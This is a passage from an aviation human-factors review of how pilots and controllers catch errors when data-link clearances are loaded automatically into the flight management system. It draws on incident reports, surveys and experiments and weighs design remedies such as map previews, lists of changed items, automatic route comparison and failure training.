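Such cases are hard to find in voluntary reports. Lennertz and colleagues first searched ASRS for altitude deviations by airline crews in cruise, and none of the 210 reports mentioned a conditional clearance. New York's records for a similar period contained 23 pilot deviations that involved a conditional clearance.

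Most of these errors are evidence about reading text rather than about automatic loading, because airliners could not load a climb and hold it until the set time. But in a 2015 report, a pilot blamed the aircraft. The crew had asked for 39,000 feet, and the controller told them to stay at 38,000 and begin the climb ten minutes later. They climbed early, and the controller noticed when they reported level. According to the pilot, the aircraft had automatically entered 39,000 in the altitude window on the autopilot's control panel, and the pilot had then carried out the change. The aircraft stayed safely separated from another only because the controller had allowed a few extra minutes.

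The pilot claimed that the aircraft had copied the altitude and ignored the time, which would be a partial load. Lennertz and colleagues suspect that this was an excuse, or that neither the pilot nor the controller knew what the aircraft could do. Their objection is weaker than it looks, because the pilot did not claim that the aircraft could wait until the set time. The report does not contain enough information to determine whether the pilot was right. If so, the case resembles Olson's experiment, in which pilots knew less about their altitude when clearances loaded into the control panel.

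Crews also misread simpler clearances. ASRS's *CPDLC Domestic Operational Issues* (2023) describes an American crew that misread the cleared altitude in a data link departure clearance and left its assigned altitude. The controller confirmed the right altitude with the crew and then cleared the flight higher.

### Routes that loaded differently from what the crew believed

A mandatory report from the Los Angeles centre describes a crew that accepted a revised clearance at 23:25. At 00:40, the controller saw the aircraft turning towards the wrong waypoint. The pilot said they had used a load option "that didn't take". The crew had apparently believed for 75 minutes that the new route was in the FMS.

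More often, the FMS loaded part of the clearance. American crews then have to enter the departure procedure again by hand, even if it has not changed. A crew leaving the Washington area in 2016 reported this sequence:

1. Both pilots reviewed the revised clearance, accepted it and loaded the new route, which began at the waypoint SWANN.
2. The copilot added the departure procedure by hand, and both pilots checked the FMS against the clearance.
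3. After take-off, the aircraft flew straight towards SWANN instead of following the published departure.
4. At about 15,000 feet, the departure controller asked where they were going, gave them a new heading, and said that many crews had made the same mistake.

The pilots said they had checked the route twice. But the message contained the words DIRECT TO SWANN, so the wrong route may have seemed to match it. Comparing the FMS with the message is of limited help when the message is easy to misunderstand.

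In 2019, another pilot did not notice that a Newark departure was missing from the FMS, although a company bulletin had warned about this and a checklist item should have caught it. The pilot could not say whether the departure had dropped out later or whether "I saw what I wanted to see". Such reports were most common when airlines first received departure clearances by data link, and then became rarer. Pilots probably learned what automatic loading leaves out, but they may also have stopped reporting a familiar problem.

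In 2017, a crew flying to San Francisco mistook an intended route change for an error. They loaded the new route and compared it with a printed copy of the message, but did not notice that two waypoints were gone. When they activated the route, the aircraft immediately turned towards a later waypoint, AMAKR. They steered back towards the old course, re-entered the missing waypoints and asked for clarification by radio. The controller replied that the direct course to AMAKR was intended, because of traffic.

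The FMS had therefore loaded the clearance correctly. The crew noticed the turn within moments, but they mistook it for a fault and undid an instruction meant to keep them away from other aircraft. An experimenter who counted only how often pilots noticed unexpected changes would have scored this crew as a success.

In a 2019 case, the crew's consent meant very little because one pilot mistook a new route clearance for a routine request to verify the route and said to accept it. The relief pilot pressed LOAD and activated the route before the first pilot realised that the button did not say "accept". Over the next ten minutes, the crew received five more messages, several about verifying the route. They found the error only by going back through the message log.

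A message can also load correctly on the wrong flight. Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* describes a September 2017 case in which the communications unit on an Alaska Airlines aircraft failed to deliver an instruction to climb. Somebody reset the unit before the next flight. It then displayed the old message as a current clearance, and the new crew climbed 1,000 feet. A timer that rejects old messages would have prevented this. James Albright, the retired US Air Force pilot who wrote the article, recalls wanting to confirm his first data link climb by radio. He writes that pilots now accept such clearances "without a second thought". This is one man's impression, but it fits the complacency explanation.

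### Who finds the error, and how

In most of these cases, a controller's question exposed the error. In the master's thesis *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, Alexander (1998) found a similar pattern in older reports. Alexander reviewed 1,091 ASRS reports from airline flights between 1988 and 1996 and kept the 245 that described a crew error and explained how it was found.

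The thesis counts 107 errors of omission, in which a pilot failed to do something, and 138 errors of commission, in which a pilot did something wrong. These definitions are broader than the ones used for automation bias. For 224 errors, Alexander could tell who noticed:

| Who noticed the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller | 118 | 53% |
| The pilot who made it | 54 | 24% |
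| The other pilot | 42 | 19% |
| Other ground staff | 10 | 4% |

Controllers probably catch a smaller share of all pilot errors than this. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to ASRS within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, so pilots have most reason to report errors a controller has already seen, and no such reason to report a mistyped altitude they corrected before anyone noticed.

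Alexander could identify what alerted the crew to 38 omissions and 52 commissions. Routine checks revealed half of the omissions but only 29% of the commissions. For commissions, the most common clue was an unexpected result (33%), such as a radio falling silent after a pilot changed the wrong frequency. The overall difference in clues between omissions and commissions was not statistically significant, but it is plausible because an omitted action has no immediate result. An altitude limit that fails to load also has no immediate result, so a routine check is the crew's main chance of finding it.

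The mix of error types hardly differed between highly automated and older aircraft. However, this comparison is less reliable than it appears. Its totals, 155 and 90 reports, match the list of aircraft only if the 34 MD-80 reports count as automated, but the thesis classes the MD-80 as conventional.

The other pilot caught 26 of the 121 errors on automated aircraft and seven of the 124 on older ones. Alexander had expected the opposite, because one pilot can change the automation's settings without the other seeing it. The result also counts somewhat against Olson's suggestion that a second pilot adds little in an automated cockpit. But the figures cover only reported errors, so they can't show how many errors the second pilot missed.

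### What pilots say they check

In a survey published in AeroSafety World (2010), Bhana asked American airline pilots how often they check. Bhana based the questions on more than 560 ASRS records that mentioned automation, the FMS or complacency.

| Check | Say they do it at least 86% of the time | Say they do it at most 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed route against the flight plan or clearance | 89% | 3% |
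| Position of a waypoint when several share its name | 61% | 20% |
| Altitude restrictions after reprogramming the FMS | 54% | 21% |
| Automation mode after reprogramming the FMS | 54% | 21% |
| Map in plan view after a "direct to" instruction | 32% | 54% |
| Automation mode after an interruption | 20% | 54% |

Pilots report checking altitude restrictions after about 76% of changes on average, if each answer is counted as the midpoint of its band. The figure for duplicate waypoint names may be too optimistic for loaded clearances, because the question assumes that the FMS displays the alternatives. In the IOW fault, the FMS selects one automatically.

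Several things suggest that the true figures are lower. The respondents were only 4.5% of the pilots at one airline, and careful pilots may be more willing to answer such a survey. Bhana's margin of error of 5.8 percentage points covers only random sampling error. Bhana also asked pilots how often they "deliberately" check, which makes the desirable answer obvious. Anonymity removes the fear of punishment but does not prevent false memories like those that Mosier and colleagues found in their simulator study.

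Bhana attributes the best results to clear written procedures. The airline's manual required both pilots to verify the programmed route independently, and nearly all of them said they did. It gave little guidance on checking the automation mode after an interruption, and pilots' answers about that check varied widely. The manual may well have shaped what pilots do, but it also gave them the expected answer. Separating these two effects would require observing pilots rather than surveying them.

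### Crews observed during the Maastricht trials

Goteman and Dekker made such observations over 11 months of data link trials in the upper airspace controlled from Maastricht. The crews set the clearances by hand, so the study concerns the conditions in which pilots check, not automatic loading. Half of each flight was outside the data link area, so the researchers could compare data link with voice.

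Pilots gave data link messages almost the same priority as radio calls, although nobody expected an immediate reply. One crew said data link let them answer when they had time, but then let messages interrupt a checklist and the spoken confirmation of autopilot settings. On a descent into Amsterdam, a late runway change kept the pilot monitoring busy at the FMS, so the pilot flying also dealt with an incoming message.

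The messages also shared a small screen with the FMS. After the first message, seven of the ten pilots counted left the screen on the data link pages instead of returning to the FMS. They said this prepared them for the next message. But pilots reading a clearance on that screen are not looking at the route they would compare it with.

Crews improved with experience. On later flights, they read messages aloud almost routinely, and the pilot handling the messages waited for a nod or a word from the other pilot before replying. Sometimes that pilot replied only after the pilot flying had set the new altitude. Nobody had told them to do this. The pilots had used data link on at most 20 earlier flights, so the study can't show whether the habit survives years of uneventful messages. They may also have been more careful with an observer in the cockpit.

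### Route messages over the North Atlantic in 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, Gander stopped issuing a general oceanic clearance to every flight, and its controllers now send more route messages to flights that are not "cleared as filed" (AIN, 2026). In early 2026, the FAA warned operators that crews were handling these messages wrongly or too late. The notice, InFO 26005, applies to private, charter and airline crews (NBAA, 2026). Gander reported more pilot errors, busier radio frequencies and a higher workload for controllers.

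OPSGROUP reports that the region's monitoring agency counted 475 lateral errors in 2025, up 71% from 2024, and 600 errors of all kinds, up 29%. These percentages imply about 278 lateral errors and 465 errors in total in 2024, so all other errors fell from about 187 to 125. The whole increase therefore came from lateral errors, in which aircraft were off their cleared route or about to leave it. The timing fits the new procedure, but the published totals do not separate loading errors from other causes. Controllers may also have found more errors because they sent more route messages and checked more routes.

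Gander's system compares the route in the clearance with the position and intended route that the aircraft reports, and alerts the controller if they differ. One common error can occur even when the automation works correctly. A controller sends a new route and asks the crew to confirm the assigned route. OPSGROUP explains that if the crew replies before loading the new route, the aircraft sends back the old one. The controller then has to find out whether the crew misunderstood the clearance or only replied too soon.

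AIN quotes Gander as describing "significant flight crew confusion" when crews fail to load a route promptly and correctly. This covers late and missing loads as well as wrong ones. Leaving the old route in the FMS is a different mistake from pressing LOAD and overlooking a fault in the result. Automatic loading would have prevented the first mistake if the crew had used it in time.

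## Designing clearance automation so that errors are caught

Whether loading or typing leaves fewer wrong routes in the FMS depends on how often each produces an error and how often somebody notices.

### Fewer errors against fewer catches

Let p be the share of clearances that end up wrong in the FMS, and d the detection rate, the share of those errors that somebody notices in time. The share of clearances left with an unnoticed error is then p(1 − d). Loading is safer than typing when:

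p_auto(1 − d_auto) < p_manual(1 − d_manual)

The numbers in this table are invented and apply to 10,000 clearances.

| Method | Errors introduced | Detection rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Loading, when nearly everything loads correctly | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Loading, when many clearances load only in part | 60 | 50% | 30 |

In both cases, crews notice a smaller share of errors with loading than with typing. Loading still halves the number of unnoticed errors when it is reliable, but raises it by half when many clearances load only partially. If loading introduced only 20 errors, it would leave no more than typing does, even if crews noticed none of them. If it introduced 60, crews would have to notice two-thirds of them to match typing. Manufacturers can therefore make loading safer by getting more of each clearance to load correctly, as well as by helping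 pilots check it.

Nobody has measured all four quantities on real flights. Cardosi and Lennertz expect typing to cause more errors than loading on most aircraft, but they add that researchers have not fully explored loading errors. In 2018, a pilot in their collection of reports apparently deleted the revised part of a route and kept the original, then decided that it was safest to print every revised route, type it in and check it against the printout. Cardosi and Lennertz object that this would probably add errors, and that cockpit printers are not certified to display clearances. They recommend counting how often controllers send each type of message as well as how often crews get it wrong. That would give an error rate, but only for errors that someone noticed.

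Errors in the clearance itself need a separate calculation because the controller makes them before any pilot types or loads the route. They arise at the same rate either way, so only the detection rate matters. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 clearances are bad and that crews who type notice 60% of them, which leaves 20. If crews who load notice only 50%, 25 remain. That is five more, but reliable loading prevents ten errors in the table, so the total is still lower. If they notice only 40%, 30 remain, and the ten extra errors cancel that reduction. Detection could also improve with loading, as it tended to in Hahn and Hansman's experiment.

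### A map preview beside the text

Before the crew accepts a clearance, the aircraft can draw the proposed route on the map next to the clearance text, so the crew can see a detour, a gap, a leg through a storm or a waypoint in the wrong place. Pilots in Hahn and Hansman's study caught more bad clearances with a map than with text, and most wanted both.

In *Recommendations Supporting Development of Flight Deck DataComm Text and Graphic Display Evaluation*, Gallimore, Munoz and colleagues (2013) tested combining text with graphics on 66 pilots at a laptop. Each pilot studied a flight plan and a map, then read a clearance and pressed a key to accept or reject it. Some saw only text beside the map, while others also saw the new route drawn on the map in green. The 39 clearances contained between one and nine elements, such as a waypoint or an altitude. Each clearance appeared in two acceptable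 and two unacceptable versions. Unacceptable versions included ones that sent the aircraft to a waypoint it had already passed or to an altitude unsuitable for that part of the flight.

Pilots did not need the drawing for clearances with one or two elements, but with three or more they decided faster when they had it. This is direct evidence that a preview helps pilots understand a clearance. The evidence that it helps them catch errors is weaker, because the conference paper compares accuracy only among the displays that had graphics. For the nine-element clearance, pilots with text and graphics correctly rejected 94% of the bad versions but accepted only 46% of the good ones. Some of the correct rejections may therefore reflect a general reluctance to accept such a long clearance.

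A map viewed from above does not reveal a deleted altitude limit unless it also prints the limits. Gallimore and colleagues added a side view below the map to show the climb or descent, but pilots then took about as long as with text alone and considered the side view unnecessary. The experiment did not include loads that deleted a limit, and a side view might be worth the extra time in those cases.

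The preview also has to show the right part of the route. Gallimore and colleagues recommend keeping the map at the range the pilot last chose, because changing the range automatically could be confusing. But a pilot in Cardosi and Lennertz's collection complained of receiving an altitude change together with a route change more than a thousand miles ahead. On a map set to 100 miles, the route would look unchanged. A note at the edge of the map could warn the pilot of changes beyond it without altering the range.

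The main drawbacks are the screen space and new equipment required. Cardosi and Lennertz consider it impossible to change how the FMS screen presents clearances on current FANS aircraft, so many crews will have to compare separate screens for years.

### Separate steps, and why another click adds little

A loaded route stays provisional until a pilot activates it, so the crew has time to find a gap, a missing limit or a misplaced waypoint before the aircraft turns. According to L3Harris' *Pilot Handbook US Domestic En Route CPDLC* (2024), the American system starts a timer when the controller sends a message and alerts the controller if no reply arrives, but crews get extra time to cross-check a loadable route.

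Activating the route before answering WILCO also saves pilots from switching back and forth between the FMS and the data link display, which the ICAO manual issued by NAV CANADA describes as prone to error. However, the controller waits longer for an answer, and the aircraft may start turning before the answer arrives.

Experiments have not isolated the effect of separating loading a clearance from activating it, so the case for doing so rests on how the system works and on incident reports. The protection is limited because a pilot can run the two steps together, as the relief pilot did by pressing LOAD and activating the wrong route within moments.

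Adding a final question such as "Activate this route?" gives the pilot no new information about the route. Nearly every load is correct, so a pilot who confirms without looking almost always gets the same result as one who checks, and gets it sooner. After a few hundred loads, the extra click can become part of a single habitual movement. The word "Verify" on every message did not measurably help Skitka's students either.

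Such a click might achieve little. Suppose that ten errors remain after the normal review of 10,000 loads. If the extra click makes a pilot look again one time in ten, and the second look reveals half of the errors, the click will catch one error for every 20,000 presses.

A confirmation that depends on the clearance's content should catch more errors. The FMS could ask the pilot to enter the altitude required at BOLDR from the controller's message, then compare the entry with the loaded route. The pilot can't answer from habit because the altitude differs from one clearance to the next. However, this brings back some typing and could itself cause errors, so it would suit a descent near high ground better than a shortcut over the ocean. The proposal is based on reasoning about habits and has no direct experimental evidence from clearances.

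### Showing everything that changed

During the review, the FMS holds both the active route and the proposed one, so it can list the differences between them. For the runway change at San Francisco, the list would need two lines, one for the change from 28 left to 28 right and one for the deletion of the 10,000-foot limit at BOLDR. The pilot would no longer have to suspect a deletion and search for it.

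One reason for such a list of differences is that Olson and Sarter found pilots were most likely to miss actions they had not expected. Olson explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits now mostly check the particular indications they expect to change, instead of scanning the instruments generally. The list would add unexpected changes to those checks.

It would also help pilots notice small changes. Cardosi and Lennertz describe a crew in which both pilots overlooked a change from 49 degrees north to 48 degrees north at the same longitude. The one-digit change moved the waypoint 60 nautical miles. In 2015, another crew still had two waypoints at 50 degrees north in the FMS after receiving a clearance through 51 degrees north. The pilots had just reread their airline's procedures for Atlantic route clearances. A third crew saw no difference between a revised clearance and the route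 already in the FMS, so it did not load the revision, despite the LOAD prompt.

These cases show that crews need help, but they do not show that a list would be enough. The closest existing aid is the plain text that the American ground system adds to route clearances. Someone involved in the programme said it "seems to reduce errors", but Cardosi and Lennertz found that the FAA had no data on its effect.

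The display should also show which parts of a clearance did not load. AIN's *Pilot Errors Prompt FAA Alert CPDLC Procedures* (2023) reports on a safety alert reminding crews to check that every part of a clearance is in the FMS before departure. A line reading "departure procedure missing" would show crews a gap that they now have to remember to look for.

Some earlier instructions stay in force even though they are not part of the new route. OPSGROUP's *CPDLC in Europe* summarises a EUROCONTROL warning that an assigned speed still applies after the crew receives a new route or level. A pilot who reads only a list of changes might miss such an instruction, so the display should keep it visible.

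The main drawback of listing the changes is clutter. A new route changes every later arrival time and fuel estimate, and a list that included all of these would make a deleted altitude limit hard to notice. Designers would have to restrict the list to changes in waypoints, procedures and limits. They would also have to make it very reliable, since a crew that trusted it might stop looking for changes it had left out.

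### Reading back the route in the FMS

To find an implementation error, one pilot can read the waypoints and limits from the FMS while the other follows the controller's message on the data link screen. In the BOLDR case, the pilot reading the FMS would find no altitude at BOLDR, and the other would see 10,000 feet in the message. If a pilot reads the message aloud instead, the other learns what it contains but not what the aircraft will do.

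A 1992 crash near Strasbourg shows how automation can act on a pilot's entry in a way the pilot did not intend. Olson recounts that the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, so the entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Repeating the intended angle aloud would not have revealed the problem, but reading out the active mode along with the number might have.

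The controller can obtain a similar readback by sending CONFIRM ASSIGNED ROUTE. Under the ICAO manual, crews should let the FMS fill in the reply if it can, mainly to avoid typing mistakes. A reply filled in this way also shows the controller the route stored in the FMS, rather than the pilot's understanding of the route. The crew still has to load the new route before replying, and the reply can reveal the missing limit at BOLDR only if it includes altitudes.

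Hahn and Hansman's inconclusive results on readback do not settle whether this works, because their pilots repeated the clearance itself. The best support comes from the North Atlantic, where controllers already find some errors by asking crews to confirm their routes. However, reading a long route aloud takes time, and while both pilots are looking at screens, neither is watching for other aircraft.

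### Comparing the loaded route with the clearance automatically

Software can compare the routes on every flight without anyone having to ask, as Gander's system does. Alerts from such systems have helped to stop errors over the North Atlantic, which is direct evidence that the method can work. Software that compares spoken readbacks with clearances uses the same principle.

A second check acts only on the errors that escape the first. If it catches a share c of them, the share of clearances left with an unnoticed error is p(1 − d)(1 − c). In the invented example of reliable loading, ten errors remained after the crew's check, so two are left if the comparison catches 80% of them.

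The value of c has to be estimated from errors that crews miss, which may also be the hardest for the software to catch. If an aircraft loads a waypoint with the right name but the wrong coordinates, software that compares only names would find a match. If the ground system sent the wrong coordinates, even comparing the loaded position with the transmitted one would not reveal the error. Suppose that six of the ten remaining errors are of this kind. Software that catches the other four still leaves six errors rather than two.

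Like the crew's own comparison, this one cannot find a clearance error, including an altitude that the controller mistyped.

False alerts are another drawback. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of correct routes, controllers would receive about 100 false alerts along with eight real ones. For tools that predict conflicts between aircraft, the *Technical and Professional Manual ATS Policy Reviews* (2026) of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) proposes that air traffic services configure the tools to minimise nuisance alerts and review the settings regularly. The same approach would make sense for route comparisons.

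Software on the aircraft could also compare the message with the loaded route and warn the crew of any mismatch before they activate it. But if the same software loads and checks the route, one programming fault could affect both steps. A separately written checking program would protect better but cost more.

### Showing how confident the system is

Automation can display how likely each output is to be right, so that users know which outputs to check more carefully. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A computer aid helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

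Pilots with the updated display had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The participants were experienced pilots, but their task was diagnosing ice, so the results are indirect evidence about clearance automation.

Marking uncertain entries is most natural with speech recognition, because the software can estimate how well each word fits the sound. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software fills in 1,000 label entries, ten of them wrong, and marks the 50 with the lowest confidence scores. If six of the errors are among those 50, a controller can find them by checking only a twentieth of the entries. The other four errors, which would include any wrong "five thousand" with a high confidence score, remain among 950 unmarked entries that now look safer than they did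 before.

When loading a route, a display reading "92% confident" would mean little, because the FMS either recognises a waypoint or does not. A plain statement that the load is complete, partial or in conflict with the database would be more useful.

### Practising with faulty automation

Pilots and controllers rarely meet a serious fault, so they have to get that experience in training. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) studied 24 people running a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had experienced the aid failing during training, while others had only heard that it could fail. The study measured checking separately from errors by recording how much of the relevant information each person examined before accepting a diagnosis.

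People who had experienced failures checked more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked little. This suggests that experience changes behaviour more than a warning does. But the experiment had few participants and took place in a setting unlike a cockpit, and it does not show how long the benefit would last through months of correct loads.

A simulator session for pilots could include a deleted altitude limit, a duplicate waypoint name and a departure procedure that failed to load. At the invented rate used earlier, one error in 1,000 loads, a pilot would meet about 4.5 loading errors in a 30-year career. Three planted faults a year would add 90 over the same period, twenty times as many. Instructors would have to vary the faults, or pilots would learn to look for the same three. The sessions would take simulator time that airlines could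 spend on other emergencies.

IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) proposes that controllers practise automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year. This would prepare them for losing a system, but they also need practice with a system that appears to work but gives wrong information, because a radar label showing 5,000 feet instead of 4,000 does not attract attention the way a blank label does.

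### Voice for urgent instructions

Data link is unsuitable when an aircraft has to turn or change altitude immediately. According to SKYbrary's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, controllers can generally expect a spoken reply within seconds, while a data link exchange can take several minutes. Voice also lets both pilots hear the instruction together and restores the readback. In the FAA simulation described earlier, controllers used data link in two urgent situations even though they had been told to use voice.

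The FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* tells controllers not to use data link for immediate or expeditious clearances unless voice is operationally impractical. Controllers must also use voice to replace a message that the crew has not yet answered. If the old message contained several instructions, the controller must restate the entire clearance, and may cancel the message only after the pilot has acknowledged the new clearance by voice. Some pilots in Lennertz and colleagues' experiment answered a cancelled message, so the danger these rules address is real.

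Giving urgent instructions by voice brings back mishearing, busy frequencies and entry by hand. But these instructions are usually short, and a pilot can set a new heading or altitude on the autopilot's control panel without changing the route in the FMS.

Voice may also be slow over the ocean. The FAA's *Advanced Technologies and Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)* makes data link the main way to communicate with connected aircraft beyond the range of ordinary radio, but requires a voice backup. IFATCA (2026) reports that a proposed performance standard for satellite voice allows 80 seconds for a complete exchange, including 30 to set up the call. But the network can alert a cockpit in about six seconds, and some people involved fear that such a generous allowance would discourage air traffic services from providing automatic dialling.

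### How the rules and guidance compare

Some of these measures are already part of normal procedure. Others appear in guidance only as general aims.

| Measure | Related rule or guidance |
|---|---|
| Map preview | NAV CANADA's ICAO extract tells crews to check the loaded route on the FMS and map before accepting |
| Separate steps | The same extract sets out read, load, review and respond |
| Marking changes | IFATCA wants controllers to be able to identify amended flight plans easily |
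| Readback from the FMS | The ICAO extract tells crews to let the FMS fill in route reports if it can |
| Automatic comparison | IFATCA wants automated systems to cross-check the data they receive |
| Displayed confidence | IFATCA considers it essential for controllers to know when data may be inaccurate |
| Practice with failures | IFATCA proposes yearly training in failures and fallback |
| Voice when urgent | FAA rules for controllers, with an exception if voice is impractical |

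The ICAO review procedure does not list altitude limits among the items to check, although a careful pilot might count them as part of a "complete" route. After the San Francisco runway change, a crew could check every waypoint but no altitude limits and still believe it had finished the review.

The FAA's *N 8900.455* requires aircraft using domestic en route data link to have a "push to load" function, but only for three types of route message. The BOLDR clearance matches two other types in the FAA's message list, one for proceeding direct from a named position and one for crossing a position at an altitude. An aircraft could therefore meet the requirement even if the pilot had to type the whole clearance.

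ICAO has also changed the recommended wording of the CLEARED TO message, which crews often mistake for permission to fly straight to the named position. The new version puts the route before the destination. IFATCA (2025) hopes this will also help controllers, but according to the NAV CANADA extract, the old version will remain on some aircraft. Better wording can prevent a misreading before anyone presses LOAD, but it does not reveal errors in the loaded route.

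The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a broader standard for the design of large aircraft in certification rule CS 25.1302, which has an American counterpart. The relevant behaviour of cockpit equipment must be predictable and unambiguous, and the equipment must, as far as practicable, let crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. An FMS that deletes an altitude limit without alerting the crew fits poorly with that aim, but the Boeing 757 entered service long before the rule existed. The rule does not specifically require a list of deletions, because it leaves designers free to choose the solution.

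ARP4791B, from the standards body SAE International, gives more detailed advice on human engineering for data link in the air and on the ground. According to its scope statement, reproduced by GlobalSpec, some of its recommendations go beyond the data link research and draw on related studies and engineering practice. The case for confidence displays and failure training also draws on sources outside data link research.

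IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) argues for keeping controllers active and having designers and operators develop new technology together. This supports designs where controllers choose the clearance, but it gives no reason to make them retype it.

IFATCA holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data that they could not check. Automatic route comparison would let them check the route an aircraft had loaded, and might therefore make them responsible for errors they cannot now see. Before introducing the tool, an air traffic service would need to decide which alerts controllers must act on, how quickly, and what they should do when there are too many.
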